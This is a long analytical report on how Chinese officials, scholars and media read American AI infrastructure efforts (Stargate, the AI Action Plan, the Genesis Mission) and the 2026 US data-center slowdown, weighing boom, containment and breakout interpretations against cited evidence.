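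The argument against Stargate is that if a lab can train a competitive model on a tenth of the chips, a data center planned for the old methods is ten times too large. American export controls also look less effective, because Chinese labs can make up for missing chips with better engineering. The participants in Li Guangmi's discussion thought the industry might see more efficient models that don't rely on enormous clusters of processors.

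The participants disagreed with Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, about how many chips DeepSeek had. Wang had said 50,000, while they estimated about 10,000 older A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, a model that Nvidia had made for China under the first export controls. The difference matters because DeepSeek's efficiency would be less impressive if it had four times as many chips. The participants relied only on public information.

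The participants thought that large data centers could still be useful, and that DeepSeek itself might achieve more with 100,000 or 200,000 chips. By their rule of thumb, a follower needs about a tenth of a pioneer's compute. OpenAI had to try many approaches before it found one that worked for o1, while DeepSeek knew roughly what the result should look like and could skip some of the failures. R1's low cost is therefore weak evidence about what the next advance will cost.

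The participants' tenfold rule supports American spending on a breakout, because somebody has to pay for exploration and the first to succeed may lead the industry. But the lead won't last if followers can catch up cheaply. They put the gap between Chinese and American AI at three to nine months, rather than the two years many people had assumed. They made that estimate in the excitement after R1, and the summary gives no data for it or for the tenfold rule.

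Cheaper models may also increase the total demand for compute. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. DeepSeek charged about 3 percent of what OpenAI charged for its premium service, according to Wccftech's *As DeepSeek Rocks the Western Tech Moat, China Pledges 1 Trillion Yuan*. If the price difference reflects the compute each answer needs, people would have to ask for more than about 33 times as many answers before total compute rose.

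Many people in Chinese industry soon took the second view. At the March 2025 annual sessions of the national legislature and the national advisory body, delegates called for more computing infrastructure. Huanqiu's *两会聚焦:国产算力崛起,AI发展路径渐明* said that DeepSeek had created mass demand for AI and put new pressure on computing capacity. Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a member of the advisory body, complained of a shortage of high-end compute and called for national clusters built with Chinese chips.

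The article reported that Alibaba planned to spend more than 380 billion yuan over three years, and that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, would spend 90 billion yuan on AI chips in 2025. These plans are better evidence than the article's general enthusiasm, since the article also promotes Huawei's cloud data centers. They don't prove that DeepSeek caused the demand, because China's AI computing capacity had already grown 74.1 percent in 2024, according to the article. But they show that large Chinese companies did not conclude from R1 that they needed fewer chips.

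### Joe Tsai's bubble warning

Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, most clearly expressed the view that the American spending was a boom. He told an HSBC investment conference in Hong Kong on 25 March 2025 that the spending figures "astounded" him and cited Stargate's $500 billion, according to *Alibaba's chair issues 'bubble' warning about U.S. AI investments* (Meyer, 2025). He didn't think such spending was "entirely necessary," because people were investing ahead of the demand they could see.

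Alibaba's Joe Tsai worried most about developers building data centers "on spec," meaning without a customer who had agreed to use them. Data Center Dynamics' *Alibaba's Joe Tsai voices concern about AI data center construction bubble* (2025) quotes him as saying that funds were appearing to raise "billions or millions of capital" for such projects. "I start to see the beginning of some kind of bubble," he said. He was describing a rush to build from the United States to Asia, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Alibaba's Tsai warns of 'bubble' in AI data centre build-out* (2025), which carried Bloomberg's report.

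Stargate is a poor example of building on spec, because its data centers were intended for OpenAI. The risk was that OpenAI would not earn enough to pay for them. Tsai's remarks combine two worries, that developers will lack customers and that customers will lack money, and one could prove correct without the other.

Alibaba has an interest in the idea that enormous data centers are wasteful. It competes with American cloud companies, American export controls limit the chips it can buy, and it gives away AI models, some of them small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer. Meyer suspected "a hint of a taunt."

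But Tsai did not oppose AI spending itself. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years, more than it had spent on AI infrastructure and cloud computing in the previous decade. That is nearly $18 billion a year, about a seventh of Stargate's planned average of $125 billion. Alibaba was also betting on strong demand, even if it thought others were spending too much.

Tsai gave no date for a crash and no measure of excess capacity, so his forecast is hard to judge. His worry about demand looked premature by the end of 2025. That November, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, played down talk of an AI bubble and said the company couldn't add servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders. Alibaba had already said it would spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had promised.

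The worry about finance has proved better founded, and some American projects slowed in 2026. Developers can also run short of power, equipment or credit, so a delay does not necessarily mean that demand for compute is lacking. As of early December 2026, the general shortage of customers that Tsai feared had not appeared, but it was still unclear whether customers would pay enough to justify the investment.

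### Did the Bank of China answer Stargate?

Within days of the White House event, several technology websites reported that China had replied with a trillion-yuan plan. TechPowerUp's *The Empire Strikes Back* (2025), which cited only a post on X, described an "entirely state-sponsored initiative" to rival Stargate that would supply AI chips to Baidu, ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The plan came from the Bank of China, a large state-owned commercial bank that is separate from the country's central bank, the People's Bank of China. According to Wccftech's translation of the announcement, the bank would provide "special comprehensive financial support" of at least 1 trillion yuan to organizations throughout the AI industry over five years. ForkLog's *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race* reported that the bank would help finance computing centers, open up capital-market funding and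 provide property insurance.

Most of this would be ordinary banking. *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance*, Bank of China's later account, describes the AI plan as one part of the bank's lending to technology companies. By the end of June 2025, the bank had more than 400 billion yuan of credit outstanding to over 2,300 core companies in the AI industry. It had also provided about 82 billion yuan through equity, bonds, insurance and leasing. Some of that credit must predate the plan or replace loans the bank would have made anyway, so the trillion yuan is not all new money.

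The two sums are also hard to compare. At the exchange rate of the time, the bank's plan comes to about $28 billion a year, less than a quarter of Stargate's planned annual average. Stargate's partners said they would invest in data centers for one company, while the bank would serve thousands of borrowers, most of whom would have to repay it. The bank's total includes insurance, which isn't investment in data centers.

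The timing is the main evidence connecting the Bank of China's AI plan to Stargate. The bank could have released the plan that week to show that China was also spending, but it is unlikely to have designed a five-year program for the whole AI industry in a few days. The bank also promised at least 1 trillion yuan to the biomedicine industry in May 2026, so the figure is not specific to AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026).

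Other claims of a Chinese response have the same weakness. López writes in *China is Keeping a Close Eye on the Stargate Project* that China's answer was "already underway", and cites at least 250 advanced data centers and other computing facilities that were complete or under construction by June 2024, seven months before Trump announced Stargate. The Global Times article on Stargate mentioned a new national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) but did not say it was a response.

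The bank's plan fits a buildup of China's AI industry that was already under way in January 2025. A closer counterpart to Stargate came in 2026, when Bloomberg reported that Chinese planners were drafting a plan for a national data-center network that would cost about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* says that state-owned telecom companies would run most of the sites and that the money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds.

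## Chinese readings of the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

Stargate was a private plan that President Trump endorsed, so it was only indirect evidence of what the American government wanted. Later in 2025 the government set goals of its own. On 23 July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race." On 24 November Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. These were among the best occasions for Chinese observers to argue that Washington wanted a lead nobody could close.

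The Action Plan begins with the statement that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to excerpts in *Noteworthy* (2025), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The White House then wrote that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It compared this with the space race, which the United States won without driving the Soviet Union out of space, so even this passage describes a large advantage rather than a permanent one.

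The AI Action Plan has over 90 initiatives, and the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, thinks infrastructure gets the biggest boost. Data centers, power plants and chip factories would receive federal financing and faster permits. The Atlantic Council also lists exports to American allies of "full technology stacks", packages that combine products such as chips, models and software.

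The Genesis Mission is mainly about research. The U.S. Department of Energy is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with experimental facilities, government data and AI systems. The goal, according to the department's *Genesis Mission*, is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The department must also choose at least 20 scientific and technological challenges to work on. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) points out that an executive order can't provide new money or legal authority, so the program depends partly on Congress.

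### The Foreign Ministry avoids the word "race"

An AFP reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the Action Plan the day after its release, saying it aimed to cement American dominance and stay ahead of China. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (2025), Guo replied in two sentences that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development, and that the emphasis "should not be on confrontation and competition."

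Guo didn't criticize the United States by name or accuse it of containment. In 2022 the ministry had said it was "firmly against" the CHIPS Act's limits on business in China. Beijing had similar grounds to object to the Action Plan, because Washington expected countries that bought American AI to comply with tighter export controls.

The ministry probably had in mind an AI conference about to open in Shanghai, which Guo had promoted earlier in the same briefing with much the same language about inclusive development and AI "for good." At the conference, China published its own plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which calls AI an "international public good," and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI. Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) quoted an analyst who saw two camps forming. But China is unlikely to have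 written its plan in reply to the American one, released three days earlier, because it had already invited representatives of more than 40 countries and international organizations to the conference.

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 25, 2025* (2025) doesn't mention the Genesis Mission, and neither do the ministry's transcripts for 26 and 28 November. Many questions on those days were about China's quarrel with Japan over Taiwan. It was also a poor time to attack an American research program, because Trump and Xi had spoken by telephone on 24 November, in a call Mao described as "positive, cordial and constructive."

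Mao's answers to related questions suggest what she might have said. On 28 November, a Russian reporter asked about Trump's claim that the United States led the space race, and she replied that China had no intention of engaging in one. When the state broadcaster CCTV asked her in June 2026 about the idea of an AI race between China and the United States, she said AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry," according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026).

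Party media was sometimes harsher. A 2026 commentary, reported by the South China Morning Post, accused "some people" in the United States of a "zero-sum mentality" and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain." This complaint about dividing the world into rival blocs is closer to containment than to breakout.

The official comments don't support the breakout reading, but they don't show that officials had rejected it either. Officials may have avoided talk of a race to appeal to countries that would rather not choose a side.

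### From staying ahead to locking in the gap

Two scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai went much further than the ministry. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025) write that the American goal has changed from "continuing to lead" (继续领先) to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距). They reason that a relative lead stopped being enough once Chinese models performed about as well as American ones, so Washington set out to make the gap a structural one that China could not close.

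They present this as their own conclusion and don't attribute the phrase to any American. It comes closer to the breakout reading than anything Chinese scholars wrote about the CHIPS Act or analysts told the Global Times about Stargate, because they claim Washington aims to make its lead permanent.

Lu and Cai describe American methods of containment: export controls, a growing trade blacklist, limits on access to cloud computing and pressure on allies. They give American data centers only a small part in their argument and don't explain how an AI lead would compound until nobody could catch up. They also think open-source models give China a way out. A chip embargo can't stop these models from spreading because people can download them, and Lu and Cai expect this approach to let China "change lanes and overtake" (换道超车).

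Lu and Cai's evidence for the change of goal is mixed. In July 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling its H20 chip to China, which doesn't look like an attempt to lock in a gap. They answer that the sales would take market share from Huawei, and that the American government would benefit from tracking requirements and a 15 percent share of the revenue. That may be true, but each chip sold would also add to China's compute, and a government that cared above all about a permanent lead would more likely have kept the ban.

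The article is also unreliable on some American facts. It dates one Trump procurement measure to February 2024, when Biden was president. The argument may be older than the Action Plan, since the journal received the manuscript on 8 July, though the authors revised it in September.

Lu and Cai's explanation of American deregulation fits poorly with their claim about a permanent lead. They say the administration loosened rules partly because companies were investing huge sums, with uncertain returns, in a technology still at an exploratory stage, which is close to the boom reading. They also warn against taking American rhetoric at face value, because new White House instructions to federal agencies kept some risk management despite the speeches against regulation.

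### The Manhattan Project comparison

In November 2024, a year before the Genesis Mission, the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who quote this call in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

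Trump's order called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project," according to Gizmodo's *The ‘Genesis Mission’*. The commission had wanted the government to acquire a new kind of AI, whereas the Genesis Mission would use AI to make progress in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. The order also noted that the Energy Department and its laboratories grew out of the wartime project, so the comparison was partly a reference to the department's origins.

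*Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that other administration officials also compared the program in scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program. A Chinese article that mentions the Manhattan Project may therefore just be repeating an American comparison.

In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University's center for AI governance judged the Genesis Mission by its "policy intensity and organizational scale" and called it a nationwide mobilization comparable to Apollo and the Manhattan Project. They didn't attribute the comparison to anyone in Washington, although Trump's officials used the same two programs.

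The comparison overstates the Genesis Mission's scale. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in wartime dollars and employed more than 100,000 people, while Trump's order provided no new funds. Xin and colleagues may have been thinking more of the plan to combine data, compute, talent and institutions in one research system. They see urgency and strategic ambition in the plan and expect it to reshape technological competition. They endorse the comparison, but in their English summary they don't predict a breakthrough that would settle the competition the way the atomic bomb was supposed to settle the war.

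Li Yan rejects the comparison to the Manhattan Project, calling the label "little more than a political rallying point" in *America's Genesis Mission* (Li 2025). Li directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security.

Li mainly argues that AI and the atomic bomb are different kinds of technology. The wartime scientists had to solve particular problems in physics and engineering, and their work was done once the bomb worked. AI improves continually as developers change its data, algorithms and computing power, and it becomes valuable by spreading through society. A secret, centralized program therefore suits building a bomb better than developing AI. Li adds that no country can monopolize a technology now that technology, talent and capital move freely, and describes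 the competition as a "protracted war" rather than a sprint.

If Li is right, a breakout is impossible, whatever Washington wants. But some of the argument is weak. Li says that the path of AI development is unpredictable, but that unpredictability could also produce a sudden lead. China's progress under chip restrictions does show, as Li says, that computing power isn't everything, but it doesn't show that much more computing power would bring little advantage. And technology and talent don't move all that freely when Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, as Li acknowledges it does.

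Li combines the industrial-policy and containment readings of the Genesis Mission. He describes it as a major effort by Washington to "solidify its dominance in AI" and says it is clearly aimed at challenges from China, although Trump's order names no country. Li writes that Americans have realized that chip embargoes and spending by big technology companies are not enough, and have added government support for basic research.

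Li wrote in English for the website China-US Focus and may have wanted to persuade Americans that racing is pointless. Still, Li's disagreement with the Fudan researchers suggests that Chinese experts had no shared position on the comparison.

Li Zheng had already rejected the comparison between Stargate and the Manhattan Project, mostly because Stargate needed paying customers. That objection doesn't apply to the Genesis Mission, a government research program that doesn't have to earn a profit. Li Yan therefore gave other reasons for rejecting the comparison. The more practical ones concern the American state: unstable funding, a strained power grid and the difficulty of getting rival institutions to share.

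### Little about superintelligence

Few Chinese sources on either American document describe a race to superintelligence. Neither Li nor Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who wrote about the Action Plan, mentions one. Lu and Cai's account of what Washington wants comes closest to a breakout reading, but it doesn't mention such a race either.

The U.S. Department of Energy's website describes the Genesis Mission as a way to harness "Super Intelligence (SI)" for energy, science and national security. A Chinese analyst who wanted to warn of an American rush to build superintelligence could have quoted that description. However, the department seems to use the term loosely for powerful scientific tools, and may have adopted it after some of the Chinese articles appeared.

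One likely explanation is that these authors think of AI mainly as a technology for improving industry and research. Li says that AI's value lies in "empowering diverse societal sectors." On that view, a country gains little from the best model if its factories and hospitals don't use it. Xiao reads the Action Plan similarly, and thinks the administration regards slow adoption in important industries as the main bottleneck.

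Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." Their judgment is about China's own conduct, but it is consistent with the lack of alarm in these articles.

### How far the state is in charge

Xiao makes the most direct case that this is a coordinated state effort, describing Trump's approach as "state-led industrial policy" combined with private and foreign investment. The plan links federal funds to how lightly each state regulates AI, which gives Washington some control over local rules. Xiao also notes that the administration wants to build data centers at what it calls "wartime speed," but doesn't conclude from the phrase that the US is preparing for war.

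Xiao probably exaggerates the government's role. The article presents Stargate as a national program with $500 billion already committed, although it was a private plan whose backers only intended to invest that sum. Xiao also lists Meta's plan to invest $65 billion in 2025 and Nvidia's plan for $500 billion over four years. These plans are evidence of private enthusiasm at least as much as of state direction.

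Li observes, however, that Trump cut federal research funding while launching a program that needs years of steady investment, and that his time in office is limited. The goals also have long deadlines. The Genesis Mission allows a decade to double research productivity, and Xiao reports a plan to quadruple American nuclear power over 25 years. Power plants that open in the 2040s would be of little use if the government expected the race to end in a few years.

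Private ownership also raises the question of whether government or industry is leading. Xiao stresses the role of the "tech right," a group of conservative entrepreneurs and investors who entered Trump's government or advised it, as do Lu and Cai. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, played a central part in drafting the Action Plan. Xiao thinks such appointments bring national policy and industry interests closer together. Lu and Cai worry that a small group with strong views against regulation will assess the technology badly and fail to balance competing interests. If they are right, American policy may serve the industry's wishes as much as any national strategy.

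Export promotion is more consistent with industrial policy than with breakout, because a country trying to keep a decisive technology to itself wouldn't normally offer full packages of it to foreign buyers. Lu and Cai write that Trump's policy is mainly to expand both technology and markets, and that the alliances he wants would revolve around American industry. They also think his aims conflict, since efficient markets need openness, economic nationalism calls for protection, and security requires control.

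The evidence on military use is stronger. Xiao reports that the Action Plan seeks to maintain American military superiority with AI and recommends agreements with cloud companies to guarantee computing resources for the military in a major conflict. According to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, the Genesis Mission also includes nuclear-weapons work. Li argues that the comparison to the Manhattan Project doesn't fit but says little about the program's military side, which leaves a gap in the argument.

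By June 2026, Fudan CGAIG saw the US government taking greater control. Its *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) divides Trump's AI policy into three steps. The administration first removed Biden's rules and promoted Stargate. It then began to steer computing power, data and models toward strategic goals through the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission. In 2026 it started to intervene directly in how companies supplied AI to the military and intelligence agencies.

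The center's main example is Anthropic, an American AI company that refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its models because it wanted to keep its bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal court blocked the designation. In a memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump told agencies to make sure that no company could disable or alter their AI systems without government approval. A week later the Commerce Department put Anthropic's most advanced models under export controls, and the company temporarily shut off access to them worldwide.

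These events can support either side. Washington was willing to coerce a leading AI company for the sake of security, as a state-led effort might require. But the agencies were also working against one another. Fudan CGAIG notes that the National Security Agency kept using an earlier Anthropic model while the Pentagon was trying to phase out the company's products. The memorandum allowed waivers for companies that agencies were otherwise supposed to drop. Li had predicted this kind of trouble in December 2025, arguing that government bodies, universities and technology companies would struggle to share their core data and intellectual property.

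The Fudan center and the Tongji scholars are more worried about how China and the United States will react to each other's military AI. Lu and Cai argue that AI deepens the security dilemma because outsiders can't easily judge what a system can do and so assume the worst. The Fudan center expects one country's military use of AI to push others to catch up, and points out that governments lack established channels for reporting accidents. An automated system could then turn a minor clash into a crisis even if neither country had a decisive lead.

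## Chinese commentary on the American data-center slowdown of 2026

In early 2025, Chinese newspapers and investors mainly doubted that Stargate's backers had enough money. By November 2026 they had other reasons for doubt. American data centers were short of electricity, residents were opposing them, New York and Texas had stopped issuing permits for large ones, and technology shares had fallen sharply after the midterm elections.

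### What slowed and what kept growing

By September, builders had delivered six of the eight buildings at Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, and expected to complete the site by the end of the year, according to *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), from the Chinese technology publisher GeekPark. The developers abandoned only an expansion next to the campus. GeekPark also reports that in March a New Mexico land agency rejected a gas pipeline for a planned 2.45-gigawatt campus, and that satellite images from April showed no large-scale construction at the site in Lordstown, Ohio.

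Wang Han (2026), in *OpenAI造“星际之门”、马斯克送算力“上天”，中国AI基建走出了一条什么路？*, reported in July that leaders of the Stargate project had left and that OpenAI was now renting compute it had planned to build for itself. Renting doesn't mean that OpenAI wants less compute, since in August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Wang gives the same amount of power for the whole original Stargate plan.

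Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still lists the New Mexico campus as under construction. On 20 November, Oracle said it had all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The company had just raised $20 billion, about half in stock and half in debt (Faisal, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*, 2026).

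Many other American projects did fail. Community opposition stopped 16 data centers in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to the climate company Relae, cited in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the halted investment at $64 billion. GeekPark cites a count showing that developers canceled at least 21 large projects between July and 4 November, compared with 23 in all of 2025.

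Some totals are much higher. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) appeared in early October, with almost three months of the year left. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, but that includes delayed projects, which may still open. The group's count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

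Politicians of both parties responded to the opposition. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers in July, Long and Webb reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026). In Texas, Republican governor Greg Abbott was the first to tell regulators to stop. The state halted grid connections on 3 August and environmental permits on 21 September, according to a participant in Silicon Valley 101's *AI撞上美国“新世界”* (2026), a Chinese-language discussion among investors and people who work on data centers.

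On 3 November the Republicans lost both houses of Congress, and the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott (Newsroom America, *Democrats Sweep Texas Statewide Races as Talarico and Hinojosa Win*, 2026). Hinojosa wants a moratorium to last until the legislature, which meets in January, can pass protections for residents (Foxhall, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, 2026). Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

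In *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, Thomas (2026) calculated how much of the country's planned capacity was at risk, but wrote that the results "don't signal the end of the data center boom." Thomas expected pauses in some of the largest markets and new rules across the country.

### Electricity and voters

State media had discussed the American power shortage before the election. In *美国算力供给面临双重约束*, a commentary for the state newspaper Economic Daily, Jiang Huadong (2026) argued that electricity was replacing chips as the main limit on American AI. Jiang cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that power demand from American data centers would rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 gigawatts in 2027. Supply was growing much more slowly. PJM, the largest regional grid operator in the United States, pays power plants in advance to be available. The auction price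 for these commitments rose about ninefold in one year and reached the regulator's cap the next.

Jiang thought the American remedies would mostly postpone the problem. Technology companies are paying to restart nuclear plants, but most of those won't supply power until after 2027, and gas-turbine makers have long backlogs. Solving the power problem wouldn't be enough, because some advanced chips take 36 to 52 weeks to arrive. Jiang also repeated a Bank of England warning that AI companies' circular financing could magnify credit losses if the market fell. The commentary doesn't predict a crash, and it ends with the effect on America's industrial advantage in AI. It therefore combines the industrial-policy reading with some of the boom reading's doubts.

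In June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate whether China was manipulating American opinion about data centers. OpenAI had reported that a group of accounts, apparently from China, was posting against the centers. Hu Dingkun (2026), in *美国民众反对数据中心建设，这也怪中国？*, published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, dismissed both as speculation without evidence. Hu cited the social media analysis company Graphika, which had found no organized or large-scale foreign campaign and said that Americans were leading the online opposition.

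OpenAI's report is some evidence, so Hu goes too far in saying there was none. But Hu's main point is sound, because a few fake Chinese accounts could have posted without having much effect. They can't explain the level of opposition in a May Gallup survey Hu cites, in which 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area and 48 percent of all respondents strongly opposed one.

Hu says that data centers raise electricity prices because utilities build new power plants and lines for them and spread the cost over all customers. The size of the effect is less clear. Hu says that prices in areas with many data centers rose 267 percent in five years. Christina Xu, a data-center investor who took part in the Silicon Valley 101 discussion, estimates that data centers raise prices by about 10 percent. Xu has an interest in a low number, and the two figures measure different things,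 but Hu's is probably a poor guide to what most households pay.

Other Chinese accounts exaggerated the legal obstacles. Wang writes that more than thirty American states had issued over 300 regulations on data centers. That number probably comes from a count of bills, many of which never become law. Data Center Watch reported that state legislators filed more than 300 bills in the first six weeks of 2026. Wang was also promoting a Chinese industry conference, and so had a reason to describe American troubles as a lesson for Chinese engineers.

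The most complete Chinese account of the backlash was *建不建数据中心，美国一道难题* (Zhang Yuehua and Wen Jian, 2026), published in the Global Times on 25 November. It reported that the House had voted 417 to 3 in September to make AI data centers pay for all the power plants and lines they need. In November the Senate voted 62 to 33 to pass a bill with further charges. Of the 34 governors-elect whose victories the Associated Press had confirmed, 32 favored stricter regulation and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

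Zhang and Wen concluded that the idea of compute as a national interest (算力即国家利益) no longer mobilized people in local politics. This complicates the breakout reading, because a government can't easily rush toward a decisive lead if voters and state officials can reject data centers. The reporters think Washington wants to stay ahead of China but doubt that it can make Americans accept the burden.

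They didn't expect the buildup to shrink much, however. They thought construction would become more expensive, take longer and move to friendlier states such as Louisiana, Oklahoma and Florida. One of their numbers looks wrong. They cite the consultancy Wood Mackenzie for a pipeline of more than 430 gigawatts and say 59 percent of it is under construction, which would be about 250 gigawatts. GeekPark cites the same consultancy for roughly 80 gigawatts, and all the data centers now operating in the country use about 60.

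### "US data, computing in China"

After the election, a joke spread on the Chinese internet that American technology companies should build their data centers in China. The phrase, 美数中算 or "US data, computing in China," plays on "East Data, West Computing," a Chinese program that sends computing work from the crowded east to western regions with more energy. On 9 November, Global Times published an editorial about the joke, *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase* (2026), which People's Daily Online reprinted. An editorial has more weight than most Global Times articles.

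The editorial calls the United States a "global AI powerhouse" with surging demand for compute, but says that its grid is lagging and that new restrictions may follow the election. It says China has cheaper energy, steadier power and the ability to plan industry and infrastructure together. The overseas edition of People's Daily had praised the same kind of planning a week earlier in *中国“算” 就是行* (2026), mostly by quoting foreign media.

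The newspaper then compares the two countries:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete a project | More than three years | About 12 months for 100 megawatts |
| Construction cost per megawatt | $8–12 million | $5.5–6.5 million |

It attributes these figures only to "some estimates." At those prices, a 100-megawatt data center would cost $800 million to $1.2 billion in the United States and $550–650 million in China, a saving of $150–650 million.

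The saving is a smaller share of the full cost of an AI data center. Ethan Xu, an energy specialist in the Silicon Valley 101 discussion, estimated that one gigawatt may cost $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. That is about five times the editorial's American figure, which almost certainly covers the building and its power and cooling equipment but not the chips and servers. On Xu's estimate, building in China would save about 3 to 13 percent of the total. American export controls also restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, the most expensive part of a data center.

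The comparison of building times may not be fair. The American figure is how long projects "generally" take, while the Chinese one is how quickly companies "can now" deliver them, which sounds more like a good result than an average. The editorial also doesn't say whether both figures include permits and the wait for a grid connection. At Abilene, construction had begun by January 2025, and builders expected to finish by the end of 2026. That is roughly two years for a campus twelve times as large as the Chinese example, although Stargate had unusually strong backing. China probably builds faster, but the threefold difference is uncertain.

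The editorial suggests that the two countries combine American research and software with Chinese engineering and supply chains, with strict safeguards for data on national security, personal privacy and critical infrastructure. It acknowledges practical problems such as network delays and intellectual property. It also describes the idea as "far from reality", for which it blames Washington alone, and the phrase as mainly a way for Chinese internet users to mock Washington's policy of decoupling. It does not address whether an American company would trust Chinese data centers with its most valuable models, even without export controls.

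The US government soon made the idea even less realistic. Zhang and Wen report that Trump threatened large fines for companies that build data centers abroad, saying that China would take them all. On 16 November the Commerce Department extended export controls to remote access for the first time.

The editorial expresses much less worry about American ambition than the newspaper's English article on Stargate did in January 2025. It raises the same doubts about power supply as the boom reading, but not the doubts about demand, because its joke makes sense only if American companies badly need more compute. On chips, it repeats the familiar accusation that the United States is trying to contain China.

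### Shen Yi's three flywheels

Two days before the editorial, Shen Yi, a professor of international politics at Fudan University, described American AI as three self-reinforcing cycles, or "flywheels," in *两天蒸发2.5万亿美元，美国AI资本会不会转向中国？* (2026), the text of a talk for the Shanghai news website 观察者网.

The first is data. Better AI attracts more users, whose activity produces data that improves the AI further. The second is infrastructure and demand. More capable AI needs more compute, so companies build data centers and buy chips, which makes AI cheaper to run and creates new uses. The third is capital. Investors who expect growth bid up share prices, which makes it easier for companies to raise money for the next round of building.

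Shen thinks the second cycle is partly an illusion. He compares it to a person trying to climb into the air by stepping on his own feet. Cloud companies buy chips, AI companies rent the compute and investors pay for new data centers, so the industry can produce a lot of revenue internally. Eventually, though, outside customers have to pay enough to cover the equipment, energy, research and interest. Joe Tsai of Alibaba raised a similar worry in his 2025 bubble warning, but Shen also describes how the trouble could spread.

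Suppose a state's new rules delay a data center by six months. The developer buys its servers later and waits longer for rent, while interest accumulates and newer chips reduce the value of its equipment. Lenders see the weaker cash flow and demand stricter terms. Other projects are then delayed too, and AI companies have to cut their research budgets. A company with a lot of debt can get into financial trouble even if growth only slows.

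He cited market movements as evidence. On 4 November, the day after the election, Microsoft rose 6.7 percent and Amazon 6.1 percent, while some data-center companies lost more than 20 percent. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, and Reuters estimated that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in market value that day. The headline of Shen's talk spreads this loss over two days. Nvidia fell 9 percent and AMD 17 percent, and the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, reached a record.

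Shen's argument was more cautious than his headline suggests. He said that the falls reflected expectations and that the Democrats had no agreed program. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45 percent of planned American capacity was in places where state policy might change, but stressed that developers wouldn't necessarily cancel all of it. He also pointed out that Trump could veto federal restrictions. That might even improve his relations with technology investors, because his veto had become valuable to them.

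The website's introduction says the talk explores how American hegemony might "defeat itself" (自我击败) through conflicts between party politics, technology capital and the effort to preserve hegemony. Shen's examples suggest how groups acting for their own reasons could together weaken the AI buildup. Washington wants AI to keep the country ahead, and AI needs investors who believe in rapid growth, but politicians also need the support of voters who dislike data centers. Three House Republicans also wanted to question Nvidia's chief executive about chips that might have reached China, which added to the pressure on a company the boom depends on.

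Shen also connects AI with American power, but his view is almost the opposite of the breakout reading. He argues that a lead in AI doesn't sustain itself, because it depends on share prices and local permits. His argument fits the boom reading best, except that he thinks a financial failure would have strategic consequences.

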